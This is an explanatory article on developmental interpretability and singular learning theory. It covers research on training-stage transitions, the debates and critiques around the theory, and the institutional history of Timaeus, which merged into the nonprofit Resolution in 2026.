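The three additional runs produced similar curves, and groups fitted to the first run classified most of their heads correctly. Two of the four runs developed only one induction head and one previous-token head, instead of two of each. Disabling heads at different checkpoints also distinguished most of the types and usually took less computation, although it separated some heads less clearly. The agreement between methods makes the structures more credible, but also means researchers could have found many of them without the LLC.

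### Solutions that disappear

Some structures form and are later lost, so analyzing a finished network would not reveal them. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* examines such a case in the regression task. Liam Carroll and three coauthors trained models on a fixed set of hidden rules instead of drawing a new rule for every sequence. A model can then solve the task by applying ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any rule, or by learning the rules in the training set and working out which one fits the examples.

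With an intermediate number of training rules, the models first behaved like ridge regression and later specialized in those rules. Ridge regression would have worked better on new rules, but specializing achieved a lower loss on the training data. The researchers tracked this change by analyzing the outputs of many models together and plotting the models' paths through training in a few dimensions.

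SLT suggests that a learner would adopt the specialized solution only when the gain in accuracy outweighed the extra complexity of storing a list of rules. That solution would be simple enough to adopt from the start if there were very few rules, and too complex to take over within the training run if there were a great many. A general solution should therefore appear and later vanish at intermediate numbers of rules, and it did. Carroll and his coauthors also estimated the LLC of their transformers, and the results supported this account.

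This is a stronger test than finding plateaus in a curve, because the theory also helps explain when the effect should occur. But it doesn't show that the tradeoff causes SGD to switch. A specialized solution might take longer to learn simply because the network has to encounter each rule many times.

The structure a network ends up with also depends on its data. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, followed a one-layer, attention-only transformer as it learned to sort lists of numbers. By the end of training, its heads were organized in two main ways. In "vocabulary-splitting", each head handles its own part of the range of numbers. "Copy-suppression" resembles a mechanism that researchers had found in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Both are simpler than having several heads handle overlapping ranges.

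Engineers often use weight decay, a steady pull of the weights toward zero, to encourage simple solutions. Vocabulary-splitting appeared with or without it. Urdshals and Urdshals take this as support for the idea that networks prefer simpler solutions even without weight decay. They also studied the model's development and identified features of the training data that determined which arrangement it acquired. The study adds a clear example of a network reorganizing itself, though the network had only one layer and a narrow task. It also suggests that stages found with one dataset may not carry over to another.

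### Training examples and reinforcement learning

If a network learns in stages, the effect of a training example should depend on when the network sees it. Before the induction circuit forms, a language model might mainly learn which tokens go together from a story that repeats an unusual surname. As the circuit forms, the model could learn from the same story to copy from earlier text. Most methods for tracing a model's behavior to its training data assign each example a fixed influence, which would hide this difference.

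Lee and colleagues studied how the influence of training examples changes between stages, first in a toy model and then in language models, where they also examined the formation of induction heads. Their work gives the idea of stages a practical use, because encouraging or preventing a particular structure would require knowing which examples matter during the stage in which it forms. A single score for each example does not provide that information.

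Researchers can also test for stages in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to obtain reward rather than to make predictions. The agent's regret is how far its reward falls short of the best it could have gotten. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends SLT to this setting, using regret in place of the loss. Chris Elliott and colleagues proved that the LLC of the regret governs how a generalized Bayesian posterior concentrates on some policies, or ways of acting, over others. They therefore expected training to move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

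They tested this in a gridworld, a simple environment in which an agent moves between squares. The agent's policy developed in stages, and regret dropped sharply as the estimated LLC rose, the same pattern of opposing staircases seen in the toy model of superposition. The prediction held in a different kind of learning, where training minimizes regret instead of prediction error. However, the theorem concerns the posterior, not SGD, and a gridworld is far simpler than the environments used to train language models to act as agents.

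## Are these stages phase transitions, and is singular learning theory needed to study them?

Some changes during training are phase transitions in the sense that a network stays near one solution for a while and then moves to another. The evidence that a shift in the Bayesian posterior underlies these transitions is good for the toy model of superposition but weak for language models. Several groups find and explain stages of development without singular learning theory.

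### S-shaped loss curves

Researchers often call any sudden drop in the loss a phase transition if the curve is level before and after it, like a backward S. In the discussion below *Announcing Timaeus*, a reader objected that this shape can have a simpler cause. The reader doubted that the drop when induction heads form has anything to do with a change in the minimum of some energy, as a phase transition in physics does, and thought the explanation in the post *Multi-Component Learning and S-Curves* was likelier.

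That explanation concerns abilities that need several components, each of which is useless without the others. Suppose two components have strengths a and b, their joint output is ab, and the correct output is 1. The loss is (1 − ab)²/2, and gradient descent with very small steps changes the strengths at the rates

da/dt = b(1 − ab) and db/dt = a(1 − ab)

Each component grows in proportion to the strength of the other, so neither grows quickly while both are weak. If a and b start out equal, their product p = ab follows the logistic equation, which also describes the early and late stages of an epidemic:

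dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)

If both strengths start at 0.01, p takes 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1 but only another 2.2 to reach 0.9. Over those 2.2 units, the loss falls from 0.405 to 0.005. A single component would improve fastest at the start, with no plateau.

The induction circuit fits this description, because an induction head depends on a previous-token head. A skeptic later argued that the same idea explains all the stages in the small language model, since several of the model's abilities depend on components that form earlier. The idea has the advantage that the shape of the curve follows from the training rule, without a posterior.

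The program's researchers answered that SLT had yielded a less obvious prediction. In mid-2023, one of them used the free energy formula to predict stages in which the loss stays roughly level while the local learning coefficient (LLC) falls. The regression model later showed two stages much like this, and the language model showed one. The multi-component explanation does not cover the LLC, so these results count in SLT's favor. However, the formula is consistent with the LLC rising or falling, and the fall in the language model was small and did not appear in every training run.

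### Dynamical and Bayesian transitions

Murfet replied to the reader by distinguishing two meanings of "phase transition". A dynamical transition happens in a single training run, when one critical point of the loss strongly influences the parameters for some time and then another does. A Bayesian transition is the first-order shift of the posterior that SLT describes. He wrote that dynamical transitions belong to the theory of dynamical systems, or perhaps catastrophe theory, and agreed that their link to Bayesian transitions is not obvious.

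The two-component example is a dynamical transition. It starts near a = b = 0, where the loss has no slope, and ends where ab = 1. The reader guessed that a Bayesian transition would be easy to prove in such simple cases, and Murfet thought this was right, though he had not read the post closely. The proof would need some care, at least in this example, because the learning coefficient is not defined at a = b = 0. That point is a saddle, since raising a and b together lowers the loss.

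It is harder to say whether a language model goes through dynamical transitions. Murfet wrote that a large network may show no clear plateau, but that it may still be reasonable to think that critical points dominate its path. Without a plateau, though, researchers need another way to tell which critical point is influencing the network, and for the small language model they have only a hypothesis.

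Murfet's proposed test for connecting the two kinds of transition, comparing LLC estimates before and after a change, can show at most that the posterior would make the same switch at some dataset size n. In the small language model, the loss fell by 0.40 and the estimated LLC rose by 8.62 during the stage when induction heads form. If we treat the start and end of the stage as two solutions, the formula puts the switch where n / log n = 8.62/0.40, at about 100 data points. By that stage, the model had trained on roughly 850 million tokens. LLC estimates have no reliable absolute scale, but even if this increase were underestimated by a factor of a thousand, the switch would come at only about 270,000 data points. This suggests that a Bayesian transition may explain very little about when the network changed, though it doesn't refute the Bayesian account, since nobody knows how to convert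 training steps into an equivalent n.

Murfet also cited work by Nina Panickssery (then Rimsky) and Dmitry Vaintrob on modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed prime p. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) reports Panickssery and Vaintrob's finding that the LLC of networks that generalize grows in proportion to p. This is evidence that the LLC measures something about the learned algorithm, and Murfet considered it evidence for a Bayesian transition too.

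The reader asked people to say whether "phase transition" means an S-shaped curve or a particular mechanism, since claiming a mechanism requires more evidence. By that standard, "developmental stage", which Timaeus adopted in 2024, is the better term for what happens in language models.

### From the posterior to a training run

In a review of the founding agenda, Kosoy argued that SLT needs two more pieces to become a theory of deep learning. The first is an account of how ideal Bayesian inference relates to SGD. Ideal inference takes far too much computation for any real learner, so Kosoy suggested extending the theory to SGD or another practical algorithm. For example, a random sampler converges to the posterior if it runs long enough, and some geometric quantity might determine how long that takes, much as the learning coefficient determines how much data a learner needs. The second missing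 piece is an explanation of what distinguishes neural networks from singular models in general.

The program's answer to the problem of SGD is that the same loss landscape shapes both the posterior and the path of training. But the landscape can affect the two differently, as the switch from pentagon to hexagon showed, and a theory of volumes alone can't predict that difference.

Critics of SLT disagree about how serious the gap is between Bayesian learning and training by gradient descent. Joar Skalse (2023) rejects the gap as an objection to SLT in *My criticism of singular learning theory*, arguing that gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling in experiments. Murfet replied that he probably saw the gap as larger than Skalse did. Vaintrob also thought people underestimated it, and pointed out that networks sometimes memorize modular addition even though a solution that generalizes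 is available. Skalse answered that a Bayesian sampler would also sometimes memorize. Settling this would require comparing how often training and sampling from the posterior produce each solution.

### Does free energy predict when a network will change?

Lakkapragada tested a possible link between free energy and the duration of a transition. The idea came from the Arrhenius equation in chemistry, which relates the speed of a reaction to an energy. Lakkapragada proposed that the number of training steps a transition takes grows exponentially with the resulting drop in free energy:

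steps ∝ e^(β × drop in free energy)

where β depends on settings such as the learning rate and batch size.

The first experiment used modular addition with p = 53. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on 40% of the possible pairs of numbers, and 168 grokked, first memorizing the training pairs and later generalizing to the rest. For each of these, Lakkapragada estimated the LLC before and after grokking, calculated the change in free energy, and plotted it against the logarithm of the number of steps in between. The fitted line sloped in the expected direction, but the points were widely scattered. The paper is also inconsistent about the sign of the change in free energy, which makes the slope harder to interpret.

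The second experiment used 60 toy models of superposition. Lakkapragada smoothed each loss curve and counted a transition wherever the loss fell by at least a tenth of its total decrease. The line sloped in the opposite direction from the first experiment's. The slope reversed again with a cruder detection method that didn't smooth the curves. Lakkapragada judged the result inconclusive.

Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because the speed of a chemical reaction depends on the height of the barrier between the two states, not on how much lower the final state is. Lakkapragada lists estimating such barriers as future work. So far, these tests give little support to the idea that free energy predicts the timing of transitions, though they don't rule it out.

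Lakkapragada also checked LLC estimates against theory in three kinds of model:

- **Low-rank linear networks.** These multiply 100 inputs by two matrices in turn, with r units in between. Theory gives an LLC of 100r − 0.5r². The fitted curve was 87.3r − 0.43r², which has the right shape but is about an eighth too low.
- **Polynomials.** A polynomial of degree d is a regular model, so the LLC should be about d/2. The estimates were lower, especially when the inputs came from a narrower range.
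- **Autoencoders.** These networks compress data and reconstruct it. The estimated LLC rose almost exactly in a straight line with the dimension of the data, which no existing theory had predicted.

Restricting a polynomial's inputs to an interval doesn't make the model singular, because two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval, however narrow. Lakkapragada suggests that it does, on the grounds that different coefficients could then give the same function. The estimator is a more likely cause of the polynomial result. When the inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the hundredth power of an input is less than 10⁻³⁰, so changing the coefficient of that term has almost no effect on the loss, and the sampler moves in that direction as if it were flat. If so, the result is evidence of the limits of LLC estimation, not evidence against SLT.

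### Skalse's criticism of SLT as an account of generalization

Kosoy's request for an explanation of what is special about neural networks is close to Skalse's main criticism. A network with 500,000 parameters can learn to recognize handwritten digits from 50,000 images and do well on new ones, even though it could also have fit the training images in many ways that fail on new ones. Skalse believes this must be because networks are biased toward simple functions. He thinks SLT doesn't explain this bias, because its theorems concern solutions with a low learning coefficient, and the theory doesn't guarantee that these are the functions people would consider simple.

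To illustrate the problem, Skalse constructed a model with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Suppose the only data point is x = 1, with the correct output 1. The functions f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ both fit it, and most people would guess the constant. But a Bayesian learner will favor x⁴, because the constant term uses five parameters and the x⁴ term uses only one, so choosing x⁴ leaves more parameters free to vary. A large model of this kind would generalize badly even though it satisfies the assumptions of SLT.

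The learning coefficient λ is 5/2 for both functions, because a model that matches either one over a range of inputs has to get five coefficients right, and each contributes 1/2. Only the multiplicity m differs, at 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant. It appears in a smaller term of the free energy, −(m − 1) log log n, which still favors x⁴. Murfet was not sure which function had the lower coefficient, but agreed that one could construct a model with the property Skalse wanted. The one-parameter model by Lau and colleagues, in which a random lookup table has a lower coefficient than a plain function, is a clearer example.

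Murfet replied by separating two questions about generalization. The first is how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalize at all. Murfet thought SLT comes close to answering this, apart from open issues such as the difference between the posterior and SGD. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize well on the data people care about. He wrote that SLT does not yet explain this, though it helps reduce the question to why networks have low learning coefficients on such data. Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism he had meant to make. Murfet also conceded that popular accounts of SLT had led some people to think the theory had answered both questions.

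Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that the learning coefficient λ already depends on how parameters map to functions, which Skalse had accused SLT of ignoring. He also pointed to Watanabe's result that a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data approaches λ/n if the model can represent the truth. With λ = 100 and 10,000 data points, the error would be about 0.01. This theorem does concern generalization, but λ is the coefficient of the true function in that particular model, so the theorem implies fast learning only if the true function has a small λ there.

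Another defender of SLT argued that neural networks, unlike Skalse's polynomial, do use fewer parameters to represent simple functions. When a ReLU network learns a function of one variable, its graph is a series of straight segments. If two neighboring segments line up, the bend between them disappears from the graph. The hidden bend can then move along the straight section without changing the network's output, until it reaches the next bend. A graph with fewer visible bends therefore leaves more parameters free. Skalse agreed that this is probably true of neural networks, but pointed out that it depends on how a model's parameters represent functions and doesn't follow from SLT.

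Skalse's own explanation is that most parameter settings of a network produce simple functions, so training is likely to find one. He thinks this makes SLT unnecessary for explaining generalization. One reader replied that this explanation has a similar gap, since other kinds of model also give little weight to very complicated functions but generalize worse than networks. Neither side had shown why networks generalize better.

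This dispute weakens the case for developmental interpretability less than it weakens the broader claims for SLT. Murfet wrote that he saw the theory's value in "understanding phase transitions and emergent structure", and Skalse agreed that it could probably help with those. But the criticism affects one of the program's arguments about alignment, which is that a network may learn a crude solution instead of the intended one because the crude solution is simpler. We can't tell which solution is simpler in SLT's sense without estimating their learning coefficients.

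### Exact singularities and finite data

Skalse also criticized SLT for relying on the limit of infinite data, where classical theory already explains why models generalize. Murfet answered that only experiments can show whether the formulas work for smaller datasets, and that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well in the toy model of superposition with only several hundred data points. But that model has 18 parameters, and the concern is usually about networks with millions or billions of parameters.

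Vaintrob develops this worry in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. SLT's predictions are correct if the number of parameters is fixed and the data grows without limit. But they depend on the exact shape of the loss landscape at its minimum, and a tiny imperfection can change that shape.

For example, the loss w⁴ has λ = 1/4. Adding a very small term to make the loss w⁴ + 0.001w² changes λ to 1/2, because the w² term dominates close enough to zero. A learner would need around a million data points before the difference affected its behavior. With a few thousand, it would behave as if λ were 1/4, although the theorem gives 1/2. The estimate from sampling would then describe the learner's behavior well, but it would not be the learning coefficient.

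Vaintrob considers this kind of approximate flatness common in real networks. One of his examples is a two-layer linear network that has to reproduce a given matrix. The task's difficulty depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure the strengths of its separate patterns. SLT's formula works if some of these values are exactly zero and the others are well above zero. In the weight matrices of real networks, singular values tend to decline gradually, with the i-th value roughly proportional to i^(−α), where α is between 0.3 and 0.5. If α is 0.4, the thousandth value is still about 6% of the largest, so there is no clear gap between the patterns that matter and those that don't. According to Vaintrob, SLT then mispredicts even how free energy grows with the amount of data, though he leaves out much of the calculation.

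His other example is modular addition. Physicists have analyzed this task with mean-field theory, which describes a large network by the statistical distribution of its neurons. In their formula, the main term corresponding to λ is an integral over that distribution. Unlike λ in SLT, which is always rational, this integral is not a rational number.

Vaintrob nevertheless admires much of Timaeus's experimental work. He argues that LLC estimates and susceptibilities are thermodynamic measurements, like the heat capacity of a material or its response to a magnetic field, and that they can reveal structure in a network whether or not singularities explain the results. He would therefore call the work a thermodynamic interpretation of machine learning rather than confirmation of SLT. This seems a fair reading of the language model experiments, which mostly show that the LLC changes when structure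 forms and rarely test the specific values or rates that Watanabe's theorems predict.

### Studying development without SLT

Researchers can sometimes derive stages directly from the equations of training. In the example with two components, suppose the correct output is s instead of 1. The product then follows

dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

and a larger s makes it grow faster. If a network has to learn two independent patterns of this kind, with s = 2 and s = 0.5, and all the strengths start at 0.01, it will be halfway through learning the stronger pattern at time 2.5 and halfway through the weaker one at time 8.5. The loss will fall in two separate steps. Deep linear networks can learn in this way when their initial weights are small, and Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, count them among the main solvable models of training. The equations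 give the order and timing of the steps, which the free energy formula does not. Their weakness is that nobody can solve them for a transformer learning from real text.

Crosscoders can be applied to much larger models. A crosscoder takes a model's activations on the same text at several checkpoints and learns one list of features that can reconstruct all of them:

activations at checkpoint c ≈ sum over features i of zᵢ × dᵢ(c)

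Here zᵢ measures how active feature i is on that text, and dᵢ(c) is the direction that represents it at checkpoint c. If dᵢ(c) is close to zero at early checkpoints and long at later ones, the feature formed in between. If it keeps its length but changes direction, the model has begun to represent the same concept differently. Researchers can read the passages that activate the feature to find out what it represents, which they can't learn from an LLC curve. But a crosscoder is an approximation that may miss features or split one into several, and it doesn't explain why a feature formed when it did.

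A third approach is to work out the finished algorithm and then look for it in earlier checkpoints. Neel Nanda and colleagues did this in 2023 with a network that had grokked modular addition. They found that the algorithm that generalizes had been forming gradually well before performance on new examples suddenly improved. The improvement came as the network removed what it had memorized. This is direct evidence that a network's structure can change gradually even when its behavior changes suddenly, and finding it required no theory of phase transitions. The approach does require understanding the final algorithm first, which is rarely possible in a large model.

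Surveys of the field now list both kinds of work together. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* includes papers on SLT alongside *Crosscoding Through Time*, a crosscoder study by Deniz Bayazit, Aaron Mueller and Antoine Bosselut. The review mentions SLT as an example of a source of useful concepts, not as a defining feature of the field.

Timaeus has also treated the two ideas as separable. In its February 2024 report, it listed "Is SLT useful in deep learning?" and "Does structure in neural networks form in phase transitions?" as separate uncertainties. Its early work on stages also looked for sharp turns in the path of a model's outputs, a method that doesn't depend on SLT. In November 2024, Hoogland said on AXRP that developmental interpretability was a subfield of a research agenda called "SLT for Alignment". That description fits Timaeus's agenda, which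 used SLT for more than studying development, but not the work of people who study development by other means.

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues assessed the program from outside. They argue that a "mechanics" of learning is emerging, a mathematical theory of the coarse properties of training whose predictions are checked against experiments. Their five main lines of evidence are solvable models, simplifying limits, empirical laws, the study of training settings, and patterns common to many networks. They discuss SLT separately, as one of several related perspectives. In their view, developmental interpretability shares their goal and also seeks a rigorous foundation for interpretability, but uses different tools from the other approaches they discuss. They see opportunities for the groups to share methods. They also list as an open problem whether networks favor functions that are simple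 in some precise sense, and if so, which measure of simplicity is right.

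## Which organizations have pursued the program?

The nonprofit Timaeus and Daniel Murfet's research group at the University of Melbourne did most of the work on developmental interpretability between 2023 and 2026. In June 2026, the leaders of Timaeus joined a team from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) to found a much larger nonprofit, now called Resolution. SLT is one of several lines of research there.

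### Timaeus and the Melbourne group

In August 2023 the founders received about $142,000 through Manifund for their first six months of research, mainly from Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch. On October 22, van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel announced that the project had become an organization called Timaeus, named after the dialogue in which Plato matches the elements of the physical world to regular solids. They wrote in *Announcing Timaeus* that Plato's theory is wrong but contains the germ of the idea that mathematics is unreasonably good at explaining nature.

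Hoogland became executive director, and van Wingerden ran operations and finances. Both had master's degrees in theoretical physics from the University of Amsterdam. Hoogland had cofounded a health-technology startup, and van Wingerden had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm. Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student at University College London, handled strategy and outreach. Hubinger, one of the main donors, also became an adviser, along with the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple. Hubinger had earlier supervised Hoogland in MATS, a training program for alignment researchers.

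Murfet was not on the staff, although the Manifund proposal had listed him in a core team of four. The announcement credited him with establishing the research agenda and said Timaeus was contributing to it. As far as the public record shows, the two groups never formally divided the work. Murfet set much of the scientific direction from Melbourne, where he supervised students. Timaeus raised money, hired research assistants and organized meetings, and its staff wrote papers with the Melbourne researchers.

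This arrangement left Timaeus short of senior people, and in February 2024 it named its main bottleneck as researchers who could set directions and lead projects. When Timaeus launched, Murfet had written that he had plenty of experience running an academic research group, but that building a scientific institution was "a next-level problem". He asked for advice on managing a research group spread over several countries and on combining fundamental research with product development. Colleagues at his university could only partly help, because Timaeus was not a purely academic organization.

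Timaeus also had to decide whether to publish results that might speed up AI capabilities. When a reader asked about this, Timaeus replied that it did not publish by default but decided project by project, and that its current projects posed no significant risk of this kind.

Murfet eventually gave up his tenured post to direct research at Timaeus, though the date is unclear. Timaeus still described his group as part of the University of Melbourne in February 2024, and by January 2026 it had named him as its director of research in a job advertisement.

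### Growth from 2023 to 2025

Later in the fall of 2023, Timaeus received $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *When you donate can matter more than where*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. In February 2024, Timaeus reported that it had only enough money to last until October and was paying well below the usual rates in AI safety research. Its staff accepted this because they believed in the mission, but Timaeus warned that it would lose excellent researchers if the low pay continued.

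In a follow-up proposal on Manifund, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus asked for enough money to extend this margin from six months to about a year. Unlike in the first proposal, Timaeus offered to apply developmental interpretability to immediate safety problems. The eventual aim was "understanding-based evals", which would test how a model works as well as how it behaves.

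Timaeus received larger grants in 2025. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025) records two in January, totaling $1,557,000, for operating expenses. Open Philanthropy, later renamed Coefficient Giving, had recommended them. The next month, Timaeus reported that it had grown from four people to eight, would soon have up to 12, and had about $2.5 million for 2025. The January grants probably supplied more than half of that money. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum lists another $2 million from Coefficient Giving that year.

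The budget had therefore grown about seventeenfold while the staff had doubled. This somewhat overstates the budget's growth, because the first grant was meant to last only six months and the first staff worked for low pay. By January 2026, Timaeus had hubs in Berkeley, Melbourne and London, and was offering contract researchers and engineers $50 to $100 an hour.

### Software, conferences and a government partner

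Timaeus maintained an open-source software package, devinterp, so that other researchers could estimate learning coefficients without writing their own samplers. It also ran a discussion group on Discord. In the months after the June 2023 summit, the founders scheduled a retreat in Amsterdam, a hackathon in Melbourne and a conference in Oxford.

These events were partly meant to recruit established scientists. The founders thought AI safety had too few senior researchers and mentors, and young people already in the field would take too long to fill the gap. SLT could attract mathematicians and physicists because it posed problems they already knew how to work on. But some of those scientists might make AI more capable. Timaeus answered that scientists were becoming interested in AI risk anyway, so the open questions were when they would start contributing and on what. This is a reasonable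 defense of steering scientists toward safety, but it doesn't show that recruiting more of them sooner is harmless.

Timaeus's later events had a broader scope. In August 2025, it held ODYSSEY, a five-day conference in Berkeley on theoretical AI alignment, with two other research organizations, PIBBSS and Simplex. From November 3 to December 12, it supported a program on the mathematics of AI safety at the University of Sydney, with Monash University and the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute as partners. According to Timaeus, a main purpose of the program was to formulate questions for the many mathematicians who wanted to contribute but lacked a clear way into the subject.

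Timaeus also worked with AISI on two projects, which it described in its February 2025 report. In the first, "singular psychometrics", they studied whether SLT could distinguish a model that had memorized the answers to a test from one that had learned a general method. In the second, they studied how far a model's parameters can be compressed, which matters for security because a thief who can compress a model has less data to smuggle out of a company's computers. This collaboration later became one of the main reasons for a merger.

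### From Sequent to Resolution

On June 10, 2026, seven people announced a new nonprofit called Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from AISI, where Irving was chief scientist and the other two were on the alignment team. Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had first asked Murfet what SLT could contribute to alignment, was not among the founders.

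Irving had worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind, and had done important early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The AISI team also had experience funding research through its Alignment Project, a grant program that started in July 2025 with more than £15 million from several backers. Total funding had reached £27 million by the time UK AISI announced the first 60 grants.

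The new name lasted two weeks, until the founders discovered that a friend and former colleague had launched a startup called Sequent about a month before they did. They renamed their organization Resolution, and gave two explanations for the name. In logic, resolution is a method of generating proofs. In geometry, resolution of singularities means rewriting a singular shape in new coordinates to make it easier to analyze. Watanabe's theorems depend on the geometric kind. Near a minimum, he changes coordinates until the loss looks like a product of powers, such as a²b², which makes the learning coefficient easy to calculate.

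The founders had hoped to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. In August, Resolution announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving, six weeks after they first discussed it. The base grant is $108 million, which includes a small budget for grants to other alignment researchers. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. Resolution didn't specify in the announcement how long the money is meant to last, so its annual budget can't be compared with that of Timaeus.

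In September, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* described the grant as its largest ever for AI safety. The grant is nearly as large as the $168 million the organization committed to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in all of 2024.

The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum treats this as a success for Timaeus's first donors, arguing that early investors would have earned extraordinary returns if Timaeus had been a startup. The essay acknowledges that it is unclear how much of Resolution's funding to credit to Timaeus, since about half the founders came from AISI. Caution is also warranted because Coefficient Giving described the grant as support for an organization "led by Geoffrey Irving" and did not mention SLT. The grant shows that Timaeus's leaders had become credible partners in a large institution, but it is weak evidence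 of how highly the funder rates developmental interpretability.

### The case for a large independent organization

Resolution argued that existing nonprofits with a theoretical approach had not yet affected how leading companies train their models, and might have only two or three years left to do so. The founders hoped to move faster by using AI systems to do much of the research. That requires more engineers, computing and money than small groups can easily manage. A larger group can also share the cost of good security, which AI companies may demand before giving outsiders access to their most advanced models.

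They also expected to gain from putting different kinds of researchers in the same building. Their main example came from the two founding teams. Timaeus's work on training might reveal the "knobs", such as the moments when an intervention would most affect a model's behavior, but not how to set them. AISI's researchers studied scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems that can do things their supervisors cannot easily check. That work might show what behavior to aim for. If superintelligence arrives within a few years, separate organizations that exchange ideas every six months would get through only a few rounds before then.

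The founders could have sought most of these advantages inside an AI company, which would also have given them better access to models. They gave two reasons for staying outside. If their research showed only that alignment is very difficult, they could say so more loudly from outside ("We might need to yell"). They also thought that safety research within the companies had narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that anyone who joined would feel pressure to work on urgent problems with current models.

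Resolution is only partly independent. It is a separate employer from the AI companies, but it needs their models for its plan to automate research. It also started with a single funder, though it intends to find others. In the August announcement, Resolution mentioned that large sums for AI safety might soon come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who would become rich when Anthropic went public. If Resolution came to rely on such donors, it would have more reason to worry about offending the companies it might need to criticize.

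The founders acknowledged that a big new organization could harm the rest of the field. Experienced researchers are scarce, and Resolution would compete with other groups for them. It also had no immediate plans to hire people who still needed substantial mentoring, which could leave those people with fewer openings. This was a change from Timaeus, which had made a point of training newcomers. To reduce these harms, the founders proposed to work closely with organizations that train researchers, advocate for smaller groups when talking to funders, and perhaps make grants of their own.

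### A federation of research teams

Resolution's founders gave it a federated structure to preserve the focus and distinct cultures of small teams. A handful of research directors, who report to Irving, each run an area and have substantial control over its research, culture and hiring. The possible areas include learning theory (which covers SLT), scalable oversight and game theory. The founders left the final list open because it would depend on which directors joined.

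Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni joined Resolution to continue work on agent foundations, a line of research associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and aimed at developing a mathematical theory of minds and goals. Their team shows how much independence Resolution's structure allows. Gillen wrote in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that most AI safety work, including the team's own, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and gives higher priority to delaying or stopping the race to build it. Gillen had also worried that Resolution's automation work might make AI more capable, but guessed that Resolution would avoid such research. The team did not want joining to count as an endorsement of everything else at Resolution.

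One would expect such disagreement in an organization that makes many different bets, and it makes Resolution's general statements a poor guide to what any one team believes. How far Resolution advances developmental interpretability will depend largely on who directs the learning theory work and how much of the money that person receives.

### Who continues the SLT work?

The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum describes Timaeus as merging into Resolution. The founding post is less explicit, listing four of Timaeus's leaders among the founders and adding that other Timaeus researchers would join them. Neither source makes clear whether Timaeus still exists as a legal entity, but its research team has evidently moved to Resolution.

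It is also unclear who leads the SLT work, since neither the founding post nor the grant announcement names a director for it. Murfet is the obvious candidate because he directed research at Timaeus and the founding post cites his reputation as a reason to expect Resolution to attract other theorists. He was still publishing on susceptibilities in 2026, in a paper with Wang that Ji and colleagues cite.

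*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, November 2026) has five authors, who now work at four organizations. Rohan Hitchcock is at Resolution but did the research at the University of Melbourne and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Jonathan Manton and Jingge Zhu are at Melbourne, Gary Delaney is at CSIRO, and Richard Scalzo has moved from CSIRO to Monash University.

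Their research extends developmental interpretability beyond language. They trained a transformer with 15 million parameters to generate 16-by-16 grids of occupied and empty squares, in which a connected group of occupied squares always stretches from the bottom to the top. The grids varied in density. Susceptibilities measured during training suggested that the model would learn this rule more easily from sparse grids, presumably because a square that has to be occupied is more surprising in a sparse grid. The researchers then retrained the model on data that included more of the sparse grids, and it did learn the rule faster. In a second experiment, a network learned to predict the motion of colliding grains. One susceptibility changed sign at about the time the network learned to handle collisions.

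The first experiment is more valuable to the program than the second because the researchers used a measurement of the network to choose better training data and then checked that the choice worked. The paper's evidence about institutions, however, is mostly about the past. It shows that people in Melbourne and at CSIRO were doing this research before Hitchcock left, and that Resolution has since hired one of them. It doesn't show whether Melbourne still has a group devoted to SLT now that Murfet has given up his post.

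Work on the underlying mathematics also continues. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, studies networks whose outputs are polynomials. The set of functions that such a network can compute may have singular points that don't come from unused neurons. Graziani proves that under certain conditions the learning coefficient at these points is exactly d/2, where d is the number of parameters minus the number of dimensions in which the architecture's symmetries let them vary freely. In these cases, the singularity makes the solution no simpler than the symmetries already do, although one might expect the learning coefficient to be unusually low there.

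## How did the stated goals change between 2023 and 2026?

The program's original goal was to detect changes in a network as it trained. By 2026, its researchers also wanted to choose training data that would give a network a particular internal structure. They still relied on singular learning theory (SLT), but phase transitions, the center of the 2023 agenda, had become one topic among several.

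| Date | Statement | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Founding agenda | Explain networks through the phase transitions in their training, and catch dangerous structures as they form |
| February 2024 | Timaeus's first progress report | Continue this work, and study how models handle unfamiliar data and which algorithms they favor |
| February 2025 | Position paper and annual review | Understand how training data shapes a model's structure and behavior |
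| January 2026 | Paper on "patterning" | Choose training data that produces a desired structure |
| June 2026 | Resolution's launch post | Gain confidence in alignment before anyone trains a superintelligence, using several theories and automated research |

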